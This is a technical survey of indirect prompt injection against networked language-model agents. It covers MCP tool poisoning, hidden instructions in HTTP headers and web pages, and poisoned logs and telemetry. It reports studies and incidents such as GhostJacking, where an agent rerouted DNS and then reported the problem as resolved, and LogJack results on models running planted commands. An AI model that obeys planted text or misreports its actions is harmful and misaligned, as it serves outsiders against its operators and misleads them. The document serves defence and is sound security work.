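# Indirect prompt injection through metadata, control messages and system state in networked language models

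## How text in network data becomes an instruction to a model

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in data that a language model will later read, and the model acts on them although its user did not write them. Networks carry a lot of data that could hold such instructions. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, lists the automated review of security and log data among the uses of language models, and a log may repeat whatever a stranger typed into a login form. A device may also report a name that its owner chose. Logs and device names are both non-prompt data channels, meaning routes other than the user's message by which text reaches the model.

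The harm the attack can do depends on what the model can do. A model that only answers questions can give a wrong answer, while an agent, which is a language model that can call tools to act on other systems, can also take a wrong action. To call a tool, the model writes a structured text request to run a function, such as reading logs or changing a configuration. The application, which is the ordinary software around the model, then runs the function and returns the result.

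### One sequence of tokens

A language model starts each call with only the input it receives. So every time the application needs output, it assembles a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), called the context, from all its sources. Most developers never see the final sequence because the provider's software puts it together behind an interface. OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025) shows the whole layout for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download and run.

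The sequence opens with a system message, which gives the model's identity, the date and how much reasoning to do. The developer's message comes next, with standing instructions and a list of the functions that the model may call. The developer describes each function's purpose in a plain English comment above its definition, so tool descriptions enter the context as ordinary prose. The user's message follows. In OpenAI's worked example, the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the model responds with a call to a weather function. The call ends with a special marker, where the application stops the model, runs the function and appends the result (20 degrees, sunny) as a new message under the function's name. The application then sends the whole sequence through the model again, including the reasoning that the model wrote before the call.

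Each message carries a role label, which marks its text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. The application sets these labels, as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains, and the model cannot choose them for its input. But the labels are themselves tokens in the same sequence as the text they describe, so they do not firmly separate one source from another.

The model writes its output one token at a time, each time computing P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones. Those earlier tokens include the developer's rules, the tool descriptions, the user's question and the weather report. They differ in their position and in the labels around them, and training makes a model more likely to obey text with some labels than with others. But no step in the calculation makes text from a tool unable to act as a command.

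Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same solution for language models. He writes that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data", and he thinks a complete fix may never come, because a model only predicts the next token. Applications label text by role, but they join it all into one sequence before the model processes it, so the labels don't keep instructions and data separate as a parameterised query does.

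OpenAI gives tool messages "no authority" by default, so a model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-level authority has delegated authority to that text. This rule describes how a trained model should behave, and OpenAI states in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. The user label covers input from end users, but it also serves as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". If an application puts a log excerpt in the user's message without marking it as quoted or untrusted, text written by a stranger carries the user's label.

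### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, acting against the operator. Alt and colleagues describe users who word their input to get past a model's safety mechanisms or make it abandon its assigned role. When the safety mechanism has been trained into the model itself, people often call this jailbreaking. In indirect prompt injection, the manipulation comes through unchecked third-party sources, and Alt and colleagues note that the model may also fail to carry out the user's own request as intended. An indirect attack can therefore harm the user as well as the operator.

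*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is someone other than the user, and gave the first systematic account of it. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker and the user were the same person. Greshake and colleagues tried the attack on code-completion engines, test applications of their own and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. They also classified the threats by what the attacker gains, reasoning that such a list would outlast any particular technique. The categories are gathering information, fraud, intrusion, spreading malware, manipulating content and making a service unusable. The demonstrations show that the attack worked on products in public use, but they were qualitative and used the models of early 2023, so they are little guide to how often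 it would succeed today.

Greshake and colleagues also classified the ways the text arrives, and their categories apply to networks too. In passive delivery, the text stays in a source, such as a device description, until the application retrieves it. In active delivery, the text goes to a system that processes incoming material automatically. Their example is email, and an alert sent to a monitoring queue works in much the same way. Users can also introduce the text themselves by copying it from somewhere and pasting it into a chat, as when an engineer pastes an error message from an unfamiliar device. A single message then contains both the user's own words and outside data.

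Some hostile data contains no instruction. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that fetches an invoice on Monday, stores the details and is told to pay it on Tuesday. A command planted in the invoice may change the agent's plan, but if an attacker has only altered the account number, the agent can follow the user's plan exactly and still pay the wrong person. A false capacity figure in an equipment record could mislead a network agent in the same way. A defence that looks only for commands will miss this kind of false data.

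### The confused deputy

This kind of problem is older than language models. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate powers on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the time-sharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data was lost.

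Every line of the compiler was correct when it was written. Hardy argued that the problem arose because the program drew authority from both its own licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which one applied to which file. He proposed using capabilities, references that each identify a file and grant the right to write to it. If the compiler had used one capability for the statistics and another, supplied by the user, for the debugging output, it would never have used its own licence on the user's file.

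Like the compiler, an agent in a network holds the operator's powers and reads text from many people. David C recommends thinking about prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, but he calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Designers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it present the right authority for each operation. This is harder with a model's tool call. In the format that OpenAI published, the call contains a function name and arguments but no field to record which message in the context prompted it, so software outside the model would have to establish that some other way.

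### What injected text can override

Developers train and instruct models to behave safely in several distinct ways. A network assistant should refuse harmful requests, such as a request to help knock a competitor's site offline. It should keep secrets, such as the passwords in a configuration file, the layout of the network and the developer's own instructions. It should also stay within the task and authority it has been given, so an assistant told to diagnose a fault should not start reconfiguring routers.

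OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) traces failures involving disallowed content, private information and commands planted in online data to one root cause, which is that the model may follow the wrong instruction. Even so, a single test won't catch all of these failures. Restarting a port, for example, is harmless and routine, so even a model very well trained to refuse dangerous requests would have no reason to refuse it. A restart ordered by planted text is wrong because nobody with the authority to order it did so.

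An experiment from outside networking shows how far this last failure can go while the other two safeguards stay intact. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) let the supplier of a product write content about that product only. A personal assistant running on GPT-5 read the content and advised simulated users, who then chose among three candidates. The attack gave the assistant no new permissions and changed no facts about the products, and the supplier received no private data. Users still authorised the supplier's product more often than they did with neutral content in all 18 combinations of test environment and user model, with average gains of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments. Since other language models played the users, the size of the effect on real people is unknown. But the assistant was plainly working for someone other than its user,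 and a test for harmful output or leaked secrets would not have detected this.

### A slow link, followed from end to end

Many agents reach their data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language model applications to outside tools and data. The official overview (Model Context Protocol, 2026) defines the host as the AI application, a server as a program that supplies data or functions, and a client as the component inside the host that holds the connection to one server. A server can offer tools, which are functions the model may ask to run, and resources, which are data to read, such as files or database records. In sampling, the request goes the other way, and the server requests that the host run a piece of text through the host's model. The maintainers deprecated sampling in July 2026, but it will stay in the specification until at least July 2027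 (Model Context Protocol, *Deprecated Features*, 2026) and keep working over older connections for at least twelve months (Model Context Protocol, *Sampling*), so an existing deployment may well have it switched on. Under the design rules in *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. The host keeps the full conversation and combines what all the servers send. The protocol covers only the exchange of context, so the application determines how to manage the combined context.

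Suppose a company runs a network assistant as an MCP host with two servers. One supplies traffic measurements, and the other holds an equipment inventory with a free-text description of every port. A partner firm operates the equipment at the far end of one link, and its technicians write the descriptions for their own ports. An engineer at the company asks the assistant why that link is slow.

| Text, in the order it enters the context | Who wrote it | Who checked it |
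|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions: diagnose faults, change nothing | The company's developers | Their colleagues, before release |
| Descriptions of the tools on both servers | The people who maintain the servers | The company's developers, on the day they installed the servers |
| The question about the slow link | The engineer | The login system, which confirmed the engineer's identity |
| A tool call for traffic figures | The model | The host, which confirmed that the tool exists and the arguments have the right form |
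| The traffic figures | Software on the company's own router | The measurement server, for format only |
| A tool call for the port's description | The model | The host, as before |
| The description: a backup line with a tenth of the main line's capacity | A technician at the partner firm, two years earlier | Nobody |
| The answer | The model | The engineer, on reading it |

The assistant correctly answers that traffic has moved to a backup line that is too small for it. It could not have worked this out from the traffic figures alone. The most useful sentence in its context was the one that nobody had checked. The company therefore cannot just strip out text written by outsiders, because the assistant needs that text to make the diagnosis.

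Some of the checks in the table are also weaker than they look. If the host used a password or token to connect to the inventory server, that is evidence that the reply came from that server, but it gives no information about the technician who typed the words. The developers' check of the tool descriptions can also go out of date. MCP lets a server announce that its tools have changed, and according to Model Context Protocol, a client subscribed to these notices will typically respond by fetching the new list. Unless the company has added a review step, descriptions that no employee has read then enter the context.

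If the technician's field contained a sentence addressed to the assistant, every row of the table would stay the same. The inventory server would return the field, the host would label it as a tool result, and the model would read it alongside the developers' instructions. Whether the model obeyed would depend on its training and the rest of the context. If it obeyed, the consequences would depend on its tools. With read-only tools, the engineer might get a misleading answer, or text from one system might turn up where it did not belong. With a tool that restarts ports, the partner's technician might be able to restart ports in a network where he has no account. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, as if they had given the attacker direct access to the tools.

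### What the attacker can and cannot do

In the threat model that fits the slow link, the attacker can only write to a data source that the language model will read. The attacker cannot change the model, the application's code or the user's request. The threat model therefore excludes direct injection, stolen administrator accounts and tampering with the model's training.

Published threat models differ mainly in how much else they let the attacker control. The model closest to the one used here is from Wang and colleagues, whose attacker writes only its own product's content and cannot alter the system's instructions, the user's instructions, the agent's tools and permissions, or the way the agent retrieves data. Girrens and Wang also trust the user's query and the deployer's configuration, but they let the attacker control entire third-party tools, including the code that runs when the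 agent calls them. Results against this stronger attacker do not transfer directly to a deployment where outsiders can only fill in a text field, though a defence that holds against the stronger attacker should also hold against the weaker one.

The single power is narrow, but using it requires little. The partner's technician did not break into anything, because writing port descriptions was his job. An attacker in his place would not need to know who will read the text or what they will ask. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the supplier fixed its wording in advance with no information about the users, and the assistant filled in the personal details from data it was allowed to read.

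Third-party servers are a borderline case. A tool description is text that the model reads, so a maintainer who writes a hostile one is using the same power as the technician. But if the code behind the tool is hostile, the company has installed malicious software, which would be a problem even if no model read the output.

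## Listing the channels through which outside text reaches the model

To secure a deployment, a team first needs a list of everything the model reads. The table for the slow link listed what the model read to answer a single question, and it revealed one sentence that nobody had checked. A full inventory covers every task the model performs, including those that run overnight with no user present.

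### Four questions about every input

The best way for developers to start is to have the application save the full context it sends to the model during each ordinary task, then trace each part of that context to its source. An architecture diagram is less useful because it shows which systems exchange data, but rarely which fields of a reply the application copies into the context. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study for the agent-security firm Signals Corps, found that even a routine check of whether a website was up could add parts of the server's reply that no browser displays to a model's context.

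Tracing a piece of text means following it back through every system that stored or forwarded it, to a person or device that could choose the words. In the slow-link example, a trace that stopped at the inventory server would have missed the technician.

The team then answers four questions about each piece:

- Who can write it? This includes anyone who can choose even part of the text. An alert that software fills in from a template still has an outside writer if it repeats a device name that a customer chose.
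- Does anything verify where it came from? A password or certificate on the connection verifies only the server.
- Does a person ever see it? An engineer might notice an odd sentence in a support ticket, but not in a field that no screen displays.
- Which tools does the model hold while reading it? The answer can change from task to task, because the application can offer different functions for each.

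The saved contexts should include some tasks that went wrong, because a failed tool call or lost connection can add error messages that never appear when everything works.

### Metadata, control messages and system state

Sorting non-prompt channels into classes helps a team find ones it would otherwise forget. One class is metadata, which is data that describes other data. It includes HTTP headers (short named fields that a web server sends ahead of each page), page markup, a file's title and author fields, the tag that names a measurement's source, and tool descriptions. Most metadata reaches the model alongside content it requested. For example, a tool that fetches a web page also returns the page's headers. Tool descriptions arrive before the model requests anything, because it needs them to choose which tool to use.

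Control messages are the requests and notifications that software components exchange to coordinate their work. Some affect the model's context indirectly, as when an MCP server announces that its tools have changed and the client fetches the new descriptions. Others enter it directly. When a tool call fails, the application may give the model an error message written by whoever runs the failing service, so that the model can correct the call. Another agent may send a request for help, and in MCP sampling a server supplies text for the host's model to process.

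System state is what a system has recorded about itself and its surroundings, such as logs, shared databases and the notes that an agent keeps between tasks. A model reads these records to find out what has happened, and they can include text that strangers typed into forms. A shared database can also have many writers. In a mobile radio network, for example, several control programs may write to a database that they all read. Records also remain after they are written, and they may not preserve the writer's name. For example, the invoice agent that Girrens and Wang describe read an outsider's text back from its own memory.

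Outsiders have already tried to influence monitoring models by putting text in the material the models inspect. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company, which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites, found customers' scripts containing text aimed at its detection systems. Cloudflare could hardly avoid this channel, because a model has to read a script to inspect it.

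The same text can move from one class to another. A header is metadata when it arrives and becomes system state once a program writes it to a log. So the class helps a team find a channel, but the team needs the answers to the four questions to judge how dangerous the channel is.

### Web pages and the headers that come with them

People and models can read different text from the same web page. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections containing six instructions for AI assistants, five of them invisible to an ordinary reader. His text-extraction programs dropped two, which were in an HTML comment and an image description. They passed on the other four as ordinary text, including white text on a white background, because they ignore the styling that hides words from people. This was one person's test of his own system, but anyone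 can repeat it on theirs.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) studied how often real sites contain such text. They processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They searched headers and pages for 3,963 known phrasings, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, code samples and articles that only discuss the attack. They accepted all header matches as genuine, reasoning that such wording has no place in a standard header.

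The search found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, which belonged to only 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000. The researchers added another 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan machines connected to the internet. They found these by searching for injection phrases, so only the Common Crawl figures can be used to estimate how common the practice is. Those figures are a lower bound, since the search would miss unfamiliar wording, other languages and text that a site shows only to AI agents.

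About 70% of the combined 15,387 injections were in parts of the response that browsers do not display. HTTP headers held 7,887, more than half. Another 1,996 were in structured data, which site owners write mainly for search engines, 675 were in comments, and 221 were in titles and other page metadata. The remaining 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When Khodayari and colleagues reopened those pages in January 2026, they found that 2,703 of these were still present but concealed, often by low contrast or an overlapping element, and only 236 were visible to a person.

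Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample. People who supply content to a platform, such as job advertisers, wrote another 17.6%, and users who post comments wrote 1.8%. An inventory that lists only "the website" as the writer would miss the last two groups.

Only 13 of the injections were meant to obtain secrets or the developer's instructions. The largest category, with 8,894, was meant to disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense. In addition, 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots. Some injections fell into more than one category. Malicious text may be growing more common, though. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google repeated its own scan on several versions of the Common Crawl archive and found a 32% rise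 in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models obey. They took 100 different injections and had 13 models summarise the pages in four forms, for a total of 5,200 runs. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts in which the model did what the injected text asked, depended heavily on the form:

| Form in which the model received the page | Attack success rate | Runs that ended in an error |
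|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, with markup and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

On plain text, the rate reached 8.0% for small models, against 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. According to the researchers, markup gives a model clues that someone hid the text, and plain text removes those clues. But the rates for HTML and raw responses were also low partly because many of those inputs were too long for the model to process. In six runs, the model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

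These rates apply to summaries, not to agents with tools. Most of the injections were also fixed strings, not adapted to the system reading them, which Khodayari and colleagues think partly explains their modest effect. An inventory should record the form the text is in when the model reads it, because the same page was several times more effective as an attack after a program had flattened it.

Andrews examined only the headers in a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl, or 217,097,223 responses. In this sample, 7,959 sites sent a header written for AI systems. Of these, 7,271 pointed agents to another resource, usually an llms.txt file, in which a site describes itself for language models. Only 30 sites attempted injection, and 22 of those were playing pranks. Signals Corps sells products that protect agents, so it had no obvious reason to understate the threat.

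Even when a signpost is accurate, an agent that follows it fetches a second document from the same outsider, and that document needs its own entry in the inventory. Another 139 sites sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified it as one. A site that can tell agents from people can also show them different pages, so a developer who checks a page in a browser may not see what the agent will read.

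In October 2026 Andrews also tested three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The models found her test headers but by default did not act on them. In nine further runs, the user asked them to follow the site's instructions, and they obeyed the headers in seven. Nine runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the pattern fits OpenAI's rule that tool output has no authority unless someone with authority delegates it. For example, if a network assistant has standing instructions to follow the equipment vendor's setup guide, the company has given the vendor's website some of its authority. The inventory should record this delegation next to the website's name.

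### A source tag in a power-grid monitor

An attacker can put a lot of text in a web page. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested a much smaller channel, the text field that names the source of a measurement.

The system pairs a language model with a control program that tracks electricity demand using German grid data and adjusts generation. At each step, the model receives the program's latest readings and estimates and writes one sentence explaining what the program did. Operators are meant to read this sentence instead of the program's internal state. The attacker can write only the source field, and cannot change any numbers or see the developer's instructions. Upstream systems often fill in such fields, so an attacker could gain this access by breaking into one of those systems or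 simply by registering a data source.

Raval and colleagues tried five standard types of injection on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini. One type made all three models reveal values from elsewhere in the prompt, such as the assumed capacity of the grid, while the other four had mixed results. The evidence is too weak to establish which model is safest, because the researchers report only one trial per combination of injection type and model, and their table and figure disagree about some of the outcomes. Still, one success shows that the field can carry an instruction, and operators who read only the model's sentence would not see the text that caused it.

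The researchers suggest restricting the field to a fixed list of values with a maximum length, although they did not test this. If a field only needs to hold one of forty source names, the restriction excludes no legitimate value and prevents an outsider from writing a sentence there.

They also tested an attacker who could change the numbers but not the text. They added 600 megawatts to each demand reading for ten steps, and none of the 30 explanations from the three models included a warning. The prompt included an instruction to concentrate on practical implications and "not the math", and the researchers tried only one size of error. A different prompt or a larger error might have produced warnings. Numeric inputs still belong in the inventory, because a wrong number can mislead a model even when it follows only its developer's instructions.

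### Descriptions that arrive with the tools

Unlike most metadata, tool descriptions exist to influence what the model does. In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the model into a tool's description or parameter definitions. When an MCP client connects to a server, it requests the list of tools and passes the model the names, descriptions and input formats it receives. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* that the specification does not require the client to check this text before passing it on.

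Huang and colleagues built a hostile server and connected it to seven client applications in November 2025. Its tools claimed to do ordinary jobs, such as adding two numbers, while their descriptions tried to make the model do something else. The researchers made a harmless request in each case and graded the outcome. Adding up their grades gives:

| What the description tried to cause | Prevented | Partly succeeded | Succeeded |
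|---|---|---|---|
| Reading private files | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Logging the user's activity | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Creating a deceptive link | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Running a script from the internet | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| All 28 combinations | 16 | 7 | 5 |

All four attacks succeeded in Cursor, a code editor. One also succeeded in Cline, a coding extension that stopped the other three.

Five of the seven clients did not check descriptions before using them, and the other two checked them only partially. Much of the protection came from the models, which refused to carry out the planted instructions. The clients are therefore hard to compare, because they did not all run the same model. Most used Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Gemini CLI ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Cursor used its default selection. A company that chose a client for its good results could lose the protection by switching models. The tested versions are also a year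 old.

A person may not see all of an input even when the interface displays it. In the study, Claude Desktop and Cline asked the user to approve a tool call and displayed every argument, but the user had to scroll sideways to read a long one. People who approve many requests also tend to stop reading them. Before counting an approval step as human review, the team should check what fits on the actual screen.

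Huang and colleagues cite two earlier projects that indicate the scale of the problem. Hasan and colleagues examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found tool-poisoning problems in 5.5% of them. MCPTox, a benchmark built on 45 live servers, ran 1,312 malicious test cases against 20 agents and recorded the highest success rate, 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini. That rate cannot be compared directly with the 8% for web pages, because the MCPTox researchers designed their cases to make agents misuse tools, while Khodayari and colleagues used whatever they found on the web and asked for summaries.

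### Ranking six inputs

Suppose a company hosts websites for its customers and runs a network-operations assistant with three jobs. Every hour, the assistant checks that customers' sites are up, and for this job it can fetch pages and open support tickets. When an alert arrives, it investigates the fault and can restart services. Each morning, it writes a traffic report without using any tools. It also keeps notes, which it reads at the start of every job.

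| Rank | Input | Class | Who can write it | Is the origin verified? | Does a person see it? | Most harmful tool available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant's own notes | System state | Anyone whose text it has read in any job | No | Rarely | Restart services |
| 2 | Alerts from the monitoring system | Control message | Customers, whose server names appear in the alerts | The monitoring system only | The engineer on call sees the title | Restart services |
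| 3 | Tool descriptions from a supplier's MCP server | Metadata | The supplier's staff | The server only | Once, at installation | Restart services |
| 4 | HTTP headers from customers' sites | Metadata | Customers and anyone else who controls their servers | The web server only | No | Fetch pages and open tickets |
| 5 | Source tags on traffic measurements | Metadata | Customers who run their own measuring devices | No | No | None |
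| 6 | The maintenance calendar | System state | Six of the company's engineers | Yes, by personal login and a colleague's approval | Yes | Restart services |

The team ranks the maintenance calendar last because only verified staff can write in it. It ranks the other five inputs by the most harmful tool available. Restarting a service counts as worse than fetching a page or opening a ticket, and either of those counts as worse than having no tools. Three inputs tie at the top, so the one with the most possible writers goes first. If two were still tied, the team would put an unverified input above a verified one, and then an input that people don't see above one that they read.

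A company that fears leaks more than outages might reasonably rank page fetching above restarts, because a request to an outside address can carry information out. The calendar's low rank also depends on the engineers writing the entries themselves. If they paste in a supplier's maintenance notices, the calendar contains outside text and moves up to rank with the other inputs that the assistant reads while the restart tool is available.

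The assistant's notes come first because of what the trace shows. An architecture diagram would give little reason to put them there, since no outsider has an account that can edit them. During an hourly check, the assistant reads the headers from a customer's website and may copy something from them into its notes. It cannot restart anything during that check, but when the next alert arrives, it reads the notes with the restart tool available. Giving each job its own notes would close this path, because the notes for alert handling would then contain only what the assistant had read in that job.

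Changes to tools can also change an input's rank. The source tags rank fifth only because the assistant writes the morning report without tools. If a developer later lets it open tickets from the report, the tags will rank as high as the headers, even if the tags and the people who can write them stay the same. The team therefore needs to revise the inventory whenever someone adds a tool or connects a new data source.

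## Protecting models that read logs and telemetry

Logs and alerts belong near the top of any inventory, because strangers write much of what they contain. A web server may store the names people type into login forms, the address each visiting program requested, and the program's user agent, a short text in which it identifies itself. The sender chooses all of this text. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system for investigating intrusions into cloud services, therefore assumes that an adversary can write part of the telemetry, meaning the logs, metrics, traces and alerts that machines produce about their own state. It recommends the same assumption for every system of this kind.

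### Why a blocked request can still reach the model

Blocking hostile traffic does not prevent injection through logs, because the block itself is logged. Researchers from the security firm Tenet demonstrated this in August 2026 at the hacker conference DEF CON and named the attack GhostJacking. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, Cloudflare's firewall blocked the researchers' request and logged it word for word. When an analyst asked an AI agent to review the event, the agent acted on the planted text and changed the DNS records to direct the domain's traffic to the attacker. It then reported the problem as resolved.

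The attack also depended on the agent's permissions. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* explains that the agent could read firewall events through one MCP connection and change the company's Cloudflare settings through another. Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a similar, potentially vulnerable set-up, six of them in the Fortune 500. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opens by claiming that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable. That claim seems to rest on how many of them use Cloudflare (42%) or the monitoring service Datadog (48%), but a company using either product is exposed to this attack only if it gives an agent these permissions.

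Tenet used much the same attack on agents connected to Datadog and to Sentry, a service that collects error reports from applications. Both services accept reports from anyone who has a key, and many websites publish their keys. In the Sentry demonstration, the service's own assistant, Seer, read a false error report and presented the attacker's remedy as its own conclusion. A coding agent that treated Seer's output as trustworthy then ran the attacker's code. A trace that stopped at Seer would have missed the outside attacker, as would one that stopped at the inventory server in the slow-link example.

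This also happens outside demonstrations. In Tenet's earlier work on Sentry, AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026). Sentry added a content filter after Tenet reported the problem in June.

Collection systems shorten, rewrite or drop some of the fields that a stranger can fill in, so not every field reaches a model. A team can find out which ones do by testing its own pipeline. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the same DEF CON, describes such a test for a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. Seymour catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survived in a production log store, then tested whether text in each one reached the agents and influenced them. The harms he lists include hidden attacks,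 tool calls chosen by the attacker, investigations diverted to a decoy, and analyses that never reach a conclusion. A test that only checks whether the agent ran a forbidden command would miss the last two.

### Planted commands and planted facts

An attacker can manipulate a model by planting commands or false statements in the logs it reads. A command works only if the model obeys it, but a false statement, like the altered account number in the invoice that Girrens and Wang describe, can work even on a model that obeys only its operator. Agents that diagnose faults are especially vulnerable to false statements because they search the logs for an explanation, and an attacker can supply a false one.

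OpenAI's rule that tool messages have no authority covers only commands. A model that followed the rule perfectly would still use the logs as information, because that is the purpose of reading them.

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on AIOps (AI for IT operations) agents, which diagnose faults and propose or carry out repairs. The attack tool, AIOpsDoom, could use only an application's public interface and had no knowledge of the agent behind it. It caused errors that left a false explanation and a harmful suggested repair in the telemetry. The suggested repairs were to install software from the attacker's source, return to an old version with a known weakness, or relax a security setting.

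The researchers tried each repair on three applications, with two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials, and counted a success when the agent proposed the attacker's repair. Another language model compared the repairs, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. The attack succeeded in 90% of trials. In a smaller test on agents that inspected the system on a schedule, without an alert to prompt them, 11 of 15 attempts succeeded.

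The researchers then replaced the false explanations with ten familiar kinds of planted command, delivered in the same way to the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack. None of the commands worked on GPT-4o, which had accepted the false explanations in 96% of trials. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of these runs.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found a similar gap in a model without tools. They asked GPT-4o-mini to label log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Each test used 200 artificial entries, 120 of which recorded attacks and carried planted text. Direct commands to label an attack as harmless never worked, but false claims that someone in authority had already cleared the entry worked 68% of the time when the model had no defences. Such a claim is partly an instruction, but it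 also gives the model a false reason to believe the entry is harmless.

Filters built to find commands do badly against planted false explanations. Pasquini and colleagues ran three prompt-injection detectors on each line that the agent read. Microsoft's and Meta's missed every false explanation, and a research system called DataSentinel missed 85%. The detectors classify text by its wording, which can be the same for a true explanation and a false one. For example, outdated software sometimes causes outages, but determining whether it caused a particular one requires examining the server, and the detector has only the text. None of the three flagged any harmless lines, so an operator would have seen no sign that they were failing.

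A human reviewer can also be fooled, because the agent may add accurate details to a false diagnosis. In one run, the agent accepted a false claim that an outdated web server was causing errors, looked up the server's exact version and added it to the diagnosis. That detail, which the attacker had not supplied, made the false diagnosis more convincing. An engineer who checked the version would have found it correct. It is more useful to check whether that version could have caused the errors, and whether the diagnosis is supported by any evidence that outsiders cannot write.

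### One model, two very different results

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026), a test of agents that debug cloud systems, shows how much susceptibility varies between models. The test stored 42 texts in real Amazon cloud resources of five kinds: application logs, error reports, output from automated software builds, audit events and logs from small on-demand functions. Ten texts were harmless, and the other 32 contained planted commands, six of which were meant to run an attacker's code. The agent had tools for reading the data and running commands, but the test software intercepted every command before it took effect.

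Eight models each read every text five times under each of three sets of instructions. One set invited the model to investigate and fix problems, another allowed it only to investigate and report, and the third urged it to carry out any fix it found. The first three columns of results below come from 160 trials per model, and the last from 50.

| Model | Ran the planted command when invited to fix problems | Ran any dangerous command in those trials | Ran the planted command when told only to report | Ran a dangerous command after reading harmless logs, when invited to fix problems |
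|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Part of the variation comes from how readily a model acts on anything it reads. Some of the harmless texts described old incidents and the steps engineers took to resolve them. Llama ran dangerous commands in 44% of the harmless trials, so it would be a risky choice for this job even without an attack.

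Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran dangerous commands of its own in 31 of the 160 hostile trials and in none of the 50 harmless ones. It identified the injection in 115 of the hostile trials, so a model that notices an attack may still be influenced by it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed the part of a planted command that it found suspicious and ran the rest, which changed a production setting.

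Four months later, Tenet reported a 90% success rate against Claude Code running the same Sonnet 4.6. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Shah counted a planted command only if the model's first dangerous command matched it word for word, whereas Tenet counted a change to the domain's records. Shah also gave the same texts to all eight models, while Tenet designed its demonstration for a particular service and an agent that could write to it. Tenet's text was written as a false security finding, so the agent could do the damage while trying to fix a problem. Tenet sells protection against rogue agents, and the news reports give its success rate without the number of runs. Even so, the demonstration shows that a company can't rely on Sonnet 4.6 to resist such attacks just because it scored zero in LogJack.

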